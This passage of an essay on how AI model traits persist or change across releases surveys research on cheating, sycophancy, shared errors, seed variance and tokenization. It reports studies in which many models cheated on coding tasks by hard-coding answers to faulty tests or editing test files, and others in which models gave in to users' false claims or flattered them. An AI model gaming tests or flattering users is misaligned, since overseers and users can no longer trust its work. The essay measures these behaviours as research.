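where a is its average distance from the developer's other models and b its average distance from the nearest rival group. A score near 1 means a tight, separate cluster, and a negative score means that the model is closer to a rival's group than to its own. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while the scores Affonso gives for OpenAI's ranged from −0.54 to −0.68. Without Anthropic, models from the same developer were no closer together than models from different ones. Anthropic's models referred to fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as the others.

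Anthropic's models may cluster partly because all six came from the neighbouring 4.5 and 4.6 generations. OpenAI's eight covered a longer period, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, which gave the family more time to change. Because the method compares vocabulary, two models that reason alike but use different words could also appear far apart.

Cooperation rates were unstable in other families. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. Part of this drop reflects the switch from Mini to the smaller Nano, but the rate among Mini models alone still fell to 6.3 percent. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, but this rate is not strictly comparable with the others because that model played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller models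 also played against one another.

Models from different developers also seem to handle social pressure differently. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 38 models in short scenes, such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for models released since mid-2025. Parikh then sorted the ways models held firm or gave in into 17 categories, six of which varied by developer in a way that release date did not explain. Anthropic's models were more likely to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and suggest an alternative. OpenAI's warned less and rarely mentioned their own nature or rules, while Google's mentioned them at three times the average rate.

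Language models did most of the classifying, and Parikh checked their labels against a human reader's. Agreement was good for most of the categories behind these findings but only moderate for a model's references to itself, so the Google result is less certain. The study also used only one wording for each situation.

### Cheating in 44 versions

In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) tracked cheating from one model release to the next. They gave 44 versions from six families the same 20 programming tasks, three times each under different amounts of pressure. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task required a program to recognise palindromes, but the correct answer for a famous palindrome was marked wrong in one of the tests. A program that followed the specification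 would fail that test, but a model could cheat by adding a special case for that palindrome or by changing the test file.

The models cheated in 64 percent of 2,640 attempts. Almost all of the models could write a correct program, so inability does not explain the cheating. The model version accounted for 44 percent of the variation between attempts, while the task and the amount of pressure together accounted for 5 percent.

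Family explained 30.6 percent of the variation in the versions' cheating rates. Random groups also explain some variation, and with 44 versions in six groups the expected figure is

(6 − 1)/(44 − 1) ≈ 11.6 percent.

Ozer and colleagues shuffled the family labels 10,000 times, and the shuffled labels explained 30.6 percent or more only 1.3 percent of the time. But seven of the versions came from an earlier experiment, and their rates were often extreme for their families. Without those seven, family explained 24.7 percent, and shuffled labels did at least as well 10 percent of the time. The effect shrank only moderately, but the smaller sample leaves more room for chance.

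| Family | First version tested | Highest rate | Latest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5: 77% | 80% | Haiku 5.5: 0% |
| GPT | GPT-4.1: 85% | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash: 58% | 100% | 4 Argon: 13% |
| Qwen | Qwen3 235B: 43% | 68% | Qwen3.8 Max: 17% |
| DeepSeek | V3 0324: 32% | 95% | V4.1 Flash: 43% |
| Kimi | K2 0711: 90% | 95% | K3.1 Pro: 90% |

Cheating rates sometimes changed abruptly from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80 percent of attempts, and the next version, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 2 percent. GPT-6 Sol cheated in 57 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released the same month, cheated in none. Ozer and colleagues estimate that differences between versions of the same family accounted for more than twice as much of the overall variation as differences between families.

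A family's history was a poor predictor of its next release. Predicting a version's rate from the average of other models in its family gave a typical error of 23.5 percentage points, compared with 26.8 points when family was ignored. The immediate predecessor seemed to be a better predictor, but this may have been due to chance.

The low rates may overstate how much the models changed, because newer versions might recognise an artificial test and cheat more in ordinary work. The tasks were also small and all of one kind, and the comparisons mix large and small models. Even so, a family's early cheating rate clearly did not determine the rate in its later versions.

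### What carries over and what each release resets

Kimi looks like the best example of an inherited tendency to cheat, though K3 could also have developed the tendency independently. K2.6 cheated in 83 percent of attempts and K3 in 95 percent, even though K3 almost certainly started from fresh weights. K3.1 Pro, which was built from K3's weights, cheated in 90 percent. If K3 inherited the tendency, it must have done so through something other than weights, such as Moonshot's data or training methods. But until July 2026, versions across all six families cheated about three-quarters of the time on average, so this kind of training may produce high rates until a developer acts to reduce them.

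DeepSeek is a contrasting case. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models eight times to name something in each of 96 categories, such as trees or colours. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same answer every time in 35 categories, but V3.2 did so in only 7. The study attributes this difference to training after the base model, so later training can undo a habit even if the base stays the same.

Adding "right?" to a question made early models from several developers more likely to agree with the user, but made recent ones less likely to. Parikh asked models to approve a choice between two reasonable options, with and without "right?" at the end. The word raised the rate of agreement by 4 percentage points in early GPT models and lowered it by 28 in recent ones. The effect went from +7 to −32 points in Claude and from +16 to −11 in Qwen, and Parikh reports a reversal within every lineage. The reversal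 was specific to that wording, since ending the question with "maybe?" increased agreement in all 45 models.

A difference between developers can persist even when all their models change. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scored models for several undesirable tendencies and compared an older model with a newer one at each of four companies. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet Anthropic's oldest model still showed less of one kind of flattery than most other companies' newest models. Similarly, selection shortened the Bahamian lizards' legs but hardly changed how the islands ranked by leg length. Four pairs of models are little evidence for a general rule, especially since Anthropic's two models differed in size.

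Hidden preferences in models that share a base behave most like inherited traits, as does a developer's characteristic manner, such as how its models explain a decision or refuse a request. How often a model cheats, gives in or agrees is much less stable, and a single release can reset it. Some of those resets were probably deliberate, since developers have obvious reasons to work on cheating and flattery. Cooperation in simple games moved in opposite directions in OpenAI's and Google's models, which is less likely to have been deliberate. A trait that nobody monitors can apparently still change as a side effect of other training.

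Even when successive models share a manner, the later one may not have inherited it from the earlier one. If the same staff write similar guidelines for every release, the models will resemble one another whether or not the new one learned anything from the old. To separate these explanations, a developer could train two otherwise identical successors, one with its predecessor's outputs in the training data and one without. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they have only the version the company released.

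## Why rival models resemble one another

Outsiders cannot rerun the training of a commercial model, but researchers have repeatedly trained many smaller models from a single recipe, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. These runs are AI's closest equivalent to the replay experiments with Lenski's bacteria. They show which traits a recipe reliably produces and which depend on chance, which helps in judging why models from rival companies so often give the same answers.

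### The same recipe, run again

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on a standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but some versions always labeled such swaps as implied. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

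Later research found that the 100 versions form two groups rather than a continuous range. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group as using grammar and the other as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate valleys of the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, like populations on different peaks of an adaptive landscape.

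All 100 versions began as the same pretrained BERT, so they could not show how much chance had affected BERT itself. Because researchers had relied so heavily on one copy of BERT, nobody knew which findings came from its design and which were quirks of that copy. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) addressed this with 25 new pretraining runs.

The main collection of repeated training runs for text-generating models is van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues' *PolyPythias* (2025). It contains runs with ten different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same times, except for two of the ten largest models, whose loss suddenly spiked during training.

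The runs agreed much less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Two models can therefore have equal scores and still get different questions right.

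Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the runs at each size to compare predictions of the next token. If two runs give token s the probabilities p(s) and p′(s), the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(s) log [p(s)/p′(s)], summed over all possible tokens,

which is zero when the predictions are identical. The runs first became more alike, while they were learning little more than how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context. The larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Each model's own predictions kept improving throughout, so getting better did not always mean getting more similar.

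At the end of training, the runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions of rare words differed more than they had before training, when every model gave all words nearly equal probability.

Most of this variation does not show up in overall loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds. Yet *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Considerable differences remained when the runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights.

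Part of the explanation may be that some abilities are all or nothing. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposed that near the model size at which an ability first appears, training runs with different random seeds either acquire it or do not, so their scores form two clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced the sudden appearance of such abilities to the model learning the attention pattern a task requires. Larger models succeed more often, so an ability that a small model acquires only by luck may be nearly certain in a frontier model, although other abilities may still depend on luck at that size.

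Some patterns recur even when the architecture changes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared transformers with two rival designs, Mamba and RWKV, training six seeds of each on the same text. All of them first relied on the frequencies of single words, then on those of word pairs and longer sequences. By contrast, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a model's random starting weights leave a statistical fingerprint still detectable after training on about 10 billion tokens. The fingerprint is purely accidental and apparently survives because training puts no pressure on the model to remove it.

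### High and low path dependence

Training is highly *path dependent* if small differences in the procedure, or in what a model learns first, change how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations. It has low path dependence if the finished model turns out much the same despite those differences, perhaps because late training replaces early solutions with better ones.

The degree of path dependence in training matters for safety. If it is high, a test halfway through training is a better guide to the finished model, and an early correction is more likely to last, but two companies that follow almost the same recipe could end up with models that have different tendencies. If it is low, their models should turn out alike, but a reassuring test result from halfway through training could no longer hold by the end.

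A model's past and its sister runs may not predict its final behaviour equally well. If a model settles early into one of two strategies, as the BERT versions seem to have done, its state halfway through training would predict its final behaviour well, but another run would predict it poorly.

Experiments on the order of training data give mixed results. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) changed only the order and found that models went through the same broad phases but spent different amounts of time in each. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found similar dynamics across runs, though data order may have mattered slightly more than starting weights.

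More drastic changes had larger effects. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up considerably worse at predicting English than models that began with English. This was true at every size tested, up to 1 billion weights. The models that began with English may have seen more of it, so order may not explain the whole gap.

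Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers behind *PolyPythias*, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it cannot recover, but that some things researchers expect to matter do not. Saphra also warns against assuming that a model needs whatever it develops. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats, but they performed better when researchers prevented this during training. So even a trait that recurs in every run may be a by-product of training rather than a good solution.

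This evidence suggests that path dependence is low for overall skill and the broad course of learning, but higher for answers to particular questions, rare words and how a model handles cases unlike its training examples. The training runs studied are all far smaller than those of frontier models, and few include the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Do rival models give the same answers?

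Two companies' models differ in much more than their random seeds, so we might expect them to disagree more than two runs of one recipe. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found striking similarities instead. They gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned every response into a vector representing its meaning and compared vectors by cosine similarity,

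cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When the task was to advertise an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two responses would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of responses to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that such pairs score near zero because they share no topic. As a stricter baseline, they used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about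 the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8, a level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of strong repetition.

Schaeffer and colleagues explained away only part of the effect. Responses in the original data passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs with different ideas. They also confirmed that the river is a popular metaphor for time. It appeared in about 80 percent of their own 750 metaphors, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They left open whether models are unusually alike, because neither study had asked people to do the same tasks.

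*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using 390 requests in 13 languages for which volunteers had already written answers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. But the models' answers were also about four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain why a single model repeats itself, but they did not run the same check on the similarity between models.

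*The One-Word Census* avoids both measurement problems, since two one-word answers either match or do not. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105. When asked to name a tree, the models chose "oak" 95 percent of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses.

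People also favour certain answers, but less strongly. In 20 categories with comparable data from American students, the top answer averaged 69 percent among models and 36 percent among people. The procedures differed, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the census used only the first. The models were not simply imitating the students. Two-thirds of the students named the United States when asked for a country, but the models did so only twice in 820 answers.

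The models also weren't just choosing common words. When asked for a vegetable, they answered "carrot" 92 percent of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is the more common word. The top answer averaged 63 percent of responses, compared with the 12 percent expected if models had picked among the answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text.

### Shared mistakes

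Two models may give the same correct answer simply because both are accurate, so shared mistakes are better evidence that they resemble each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent.

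Comparing models' shared errors with random choice makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because it was tempting. Human law students might make many of the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also examined why some pairs of models make similar errors. On the four-option questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, and more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies. The link with accuracy could mean that better models are converging, or that some of the official answers are wrong. In that case, two good models that agreed on the correct answer would both be marked wrong.

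Convergence does not easily explain one result. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22 percent of the 14,042 questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, or roughly 3,000 times. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Either the models have an undisclosed connection or the data contain an error. Counting companies may therefore overstate the number of separate lineages.

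### Convergence, ancestry or copying?

Rival models may share a trait because each developer independently arrived at a good solution. The models may also have inherited it from a common ancestor, such as an earlier model or a training recipe, or it may have spread between lineages by *horizontal transfer*, through web text, published methods, distillation or staff who change employers. Only independent convergence is evidence against contingency, because if every model got the trait from one source, a different source could have given them all a different one.

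| Explanation | Where the trait should appear | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | In lineages with no common source, wherever the trait is useful | Changing the task so that the trait no longer helps |
| Common ancestry | In the descendants of one model or recipe, including useless details | Starting from an unrelated ancestor |
| Horizontal transfer | In unrelated lineages, but only after contact with the source | Keeping the source out of the training data |

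Details that serve no purpose are especially good evidence that models share a source. Scholars who reconstruct a manuscript's history look for shared copying errors, because two scribes might both write the correct word but are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. In AI, a good candidate is an arbitrary choice that differs between training runs of the same recipe but is the same in rival companies' models. No task requires a model to say "serendipity", so the word's popularity among models suggests a common source.

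The OLMo models allow a partial test because the Allen Institute for AI publishes them along with their training data. *The One-Word Census* asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never chose "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, it chose the word 14 percent of the time. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in some of the data it was the most common output of a synthetic tool for generating random words. This makes transfer through machine-written data plausible. Later training cut the word's share to 2 percent, so the OLMo results do not explain why other models choose it so often.

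More ordinary answers seem to originate earlier in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that models already gave very similar answers after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. It suggested that fine-tuning either creates the similarity or reveals preferences that the base model already had. The census supports the second explanation for most categories. Among the most popular answers, base models gave the overall favourite the highest probability in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning then made models much more likely to give that answer.

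Later training stages can bring different models' longer answers closer together. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage. The average distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after training on preferences and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Both models come from the Allen Institute, however, so the convergence could reflect a shared training recipe.

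There is direct evidence that machine-written data can erase much of the difference between lineages. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written a response, and it was right 96.5 percent of the time. After both models were fine-tuned on the same synthetic data, its accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Unlike most subliminal learning, this convergence does not require a shared starting model.

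According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers of open models routinely train them on data from closed ones. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to measure the practice and found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Part of its evidence was that models gave similar responses or were confused about their own identity. Similar responses could also result from convergence, but a model that mistakes itself for a rival's product has probably learned from text by or about that product.

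Ancestry has a weaker but detectable effect. In the census, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family in 56 of 93 cases, compared with about 43 expected from each model's general tendency to avoid popular answers. This fits the vendor signatures in other kinds of behaviour, but rival families also overlap considerably, since the closest match came from a different family in the other 37 cases.

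A clean test of convergence would need teams that had never exchanged staff, methods or data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data, because they draw on the same web pages, books and code. Even with separate data, the cause of any resemblance would remain uncertain. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models trained on entirely different photographs of faces developed similar internal representations.

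Resemblance that comes from shared human writing probably depends little on which companies survived. If models say "oak" because of how English speakers write about oaks, the answer would probably recur in any history of AI that used the same web. It would still be contingent on what people had written, and a model trained on another culture's texts might name another tree.

### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

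The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the boldest claim of convergence. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or whether they process images or text. If this is true, much of what models learn would not depend on who built them.

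Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and comparing the vectors that each model computes. A local measure looks at neighbours. For each item, it finds the k items with the closest vectors in each model and calculates

|N_A ∩ N_B| / k,

where N_A and N_B are the two sets of neighbours. If both models place a cat near a dog and a fox, the overlap is high. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of vectors, including distant items.

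*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even without a real resemblance. Networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers to compare, and the best match among many pairs will be high partly by luck. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items so that they no longer matched and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours.

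*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can make global convergence disappear when applied to the best match among layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that models might converge on the structure of the observations they share rather than on reality. They could then all have the same blind spots because people photograph and write about the same things.

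Agreement between image models and language models is still some of the best evidence for genuine convergence. Their training data overlaps much less than that of two chatbots, and neither usually learns by imitating the other. *Displacement Geometry* also found almost no similarity between untrained networks of the same designs, so architecture alone does not produce the resemblance. But this evidence concerns which things models treat as alike, and gives no reason to think separate lineages would converge on the same manners or willingness to cheat.

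### How many independent lineages are there?

Shared errors reduce the benefit of consulting several models. Suppose that n models have errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

The average of m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent models,

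m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It averaged 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Three models then count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would count as only 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

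This is a fair measure of how little averaging the forecasts helps, but a poor measure of how closely the models are related. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since the models face the same outcomes, their errors are correlated even if their forecasts have nothing in common. If two forecasters guess independently of each other and of the outcome, the correlation is

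r = w/(v + w),

where v is the variance of each one's guesses and w is the variance of the outcomes. With guesses that have a standard deviation of 0.2, v is 0.04. If 40 percent of the outcomes are yes, w is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and r is 0.86. Two people picking unrelated numbers could therefore have more strongly correlated errors than GPT-4o and Claude.

The direction of the forecasting errors is better evidence of resemblance. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

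Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a measure less vulnerable to this problem. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty.

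At a correlation of 0.39, four developers count as 1.8 independent ones. Adding a fifth raises the figure to only 1.95, and losing one of the four lowers it to 1.7. For errors like these, the survival of one more company makes little difference, because its rivals also make most of its mistakes.

Independent founders have to be counted separately for each trait, so the founder formula from earlier, (1 − p)^n, has no single correct n. Four companies are still four separate employers, and they may count as nearly four for a trait such as cheating, which has varied widely between their models. For a trait that spread from one source, the number of developers today matters less than the number of independent sources they could have taken it from. If dozens of companies trained on the output of one early chatbot, n is 1 for the habits they took from it.

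## Whether an early trait can be undone

A habit that dozens of companies took from one early chatbot may last for years and still be easy to remove, because perhaps nobody has tried. Citrate stayed in Lenski's growth medium for decades, although any laboratory could have left it out. Suppose that each new release of a model has a probability q of losing some trait. The trait then survives k releases with probability

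(1 − q)^k.

If each release has a 5 percent chance of losing a trait, the trait has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten releases. Survival through ten releases is therefore weak evidence that a trait cannot be changed, because a trait that developers seldom try to change would often survive too. Cases where developers tried to change a trait are more informative.

### What removal requires

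A trait can be removed only if someone notices it and the developer wants it gone. The developer must also be able to retrain the model without losing what users value, and must keep the old model's data from bringing the trait back.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that was hard to remove even though nobody needed it. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. That did not look alarming at the time, but the habit grew much worse with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained

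(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as many as the average response without it. In training, the reward for a nerdy style had tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without Nerdy. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users restore the habit by deleting the instruction.

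Mentions of goblins are at least easy to find, because a filter can search for the word. A preference passed on through lists of numbers, like the one for owls, would get past such a filter.

### A new constitution for Claude

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from May 2023, was a list of principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply these guidelines to new situations. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution instead explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

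Anthropic had started training Claude on the new text before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. The document was not in the model's instructions, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was part of Claude's training. The redesign had therefore changed the model's weights, at least enough for the model to recite the text. This does not show how much the new text changed Claude's behaviour, since Anthropic changes many other things between releases.

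Anthropic had noticed the fault and wanted to remove it. Retraining added little cost because the company trains new models anyway. It is less clear whether anything from the older models returned through the training data. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses the constitution to write training data, so an older model's habits could enter the examples that teach a newer model its principles.

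The redesign also had limits. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic replaced its early principles but has so far kept the method of training a model on written principles, which it had used since 2023.

### Why models still read tokens

Developers have been slower to give up *byte-pair encoding*, the usual way of splitting text into tokens. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Byte-pair encoding starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. "T" and "h" might become "th", which might then join with "e"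 to make "the". The model receives only a number for each token, so its input does not show how a word is spelled.

At the end of 2025, every leading language model still used words or pieces of words as tokens, according to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists several known faults of this approach, including poor spelling, a bias towards English and odd behaviour when a prompt stops in the middle of a word.

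Some details of the convention go back to OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that the Chinese model families Qwen, MiniCPM and MiniMax all inherited GPT-2's scheme for handling bytes. Qwen and MiniCPM list the 256 bytes in GPT-2's order instead of numerical order. Thirteen of the 256 can never occur in valid text, but all four models examined still have entries for them, whose weights were apparently never trained. These entries are left over from an earlier model and cause too little trouble for anyone to remove them.

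Uneven coverage of languages matters more. With Qwen3.8's vocabulary, the average token covers 4.43 bytes of English web text but only 1.90 bytes of Amharic. An Amharic letter takes three bytes, so the average token holds less than one letter, and anyone who pays by the token pays much more to write in Amharic than in English.

Increasing returns probably help keep the convention of subword tokenization in place. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-pair encoding is the default in the most popular training software, and credits its dominance partly to the influence of GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral. But subword tokenization also saves computation. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single bytes and others on ordinary tokens. The byte models predicted text better than ordinary models with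 the same number of weights, but worse than ordinary models with the same training computation. At a billion weights, the byte model scored 99.6 percent on a test of spelling and word manipulation, compared with 76.4 percent for the ordinary model. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that tokens also beat bytes in diffusion language models at both sizes it tested.

The usual yardstick may flatter tokens. Researchers compare such models by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that even untrained models get different scores. If a model gives all V tokens in its vocabulary equal probability, its score is

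log₂ V / (average bytes per token).

An untrained model that guesses uniformly among single bytes scores log₂ 256, or 8, bits per byte. With Qwen's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and 4.43 bytes per token, the score is 17.9/4.43, or about 4. Lower is better, so tokens look twice as good before either model has learned anything. Wang and colleagues used this measure, so part of the tokens' advantage at equal computation could come from the measure itself, which would make a fault in tokenization harder to notice.

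An existing model can be converted from tokens to bytes with relatively little training. Minixhofer and colleagues did it with less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary to 384 entries, kept nearly all its other weights and continued training for about 1,430 GPU-hours. Its score on a test of spelling and word manipulation rose from 75.2 to 84.0. It roughly matched the original on several general tests and lost 4 to 6 points on others. But it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed, because it had to produce every byte separately. Developers could abandon tokens, but most users would presumably prefer the faster model.

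The conversion also exposed a conflict between keeping a model's abilities and removing its habits. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that a model kept its accuracy when they trained it on its own current answers. All four recipes that used text from people or other models lowered its accuracy by 5 to 14 points. A model's own answers are therefore the safest data for preserving the abilities users like, but also the most likely to preserve habits they dislike.

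Removing a habit can also damage a model's other abilities. The converted model repeated phrases in 46 percent of its answers. When the team trained it directly against repetition, the share of faulty answers fell from 11.9 to 7.7 percent, but its score on 300 mathematics problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 percent. When they first trained it on its own shortest correct answers, the score fell only to 92.7 percent. A later attempt cut faulty answers to 0.2 percent, largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered.

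A particular vocabulary is much easier to replace than the whole convention. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new vocabulary in April 2026, although the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens with it. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison says he believes this was the first Claude model to get such a change.

### Could some choices become permanent?

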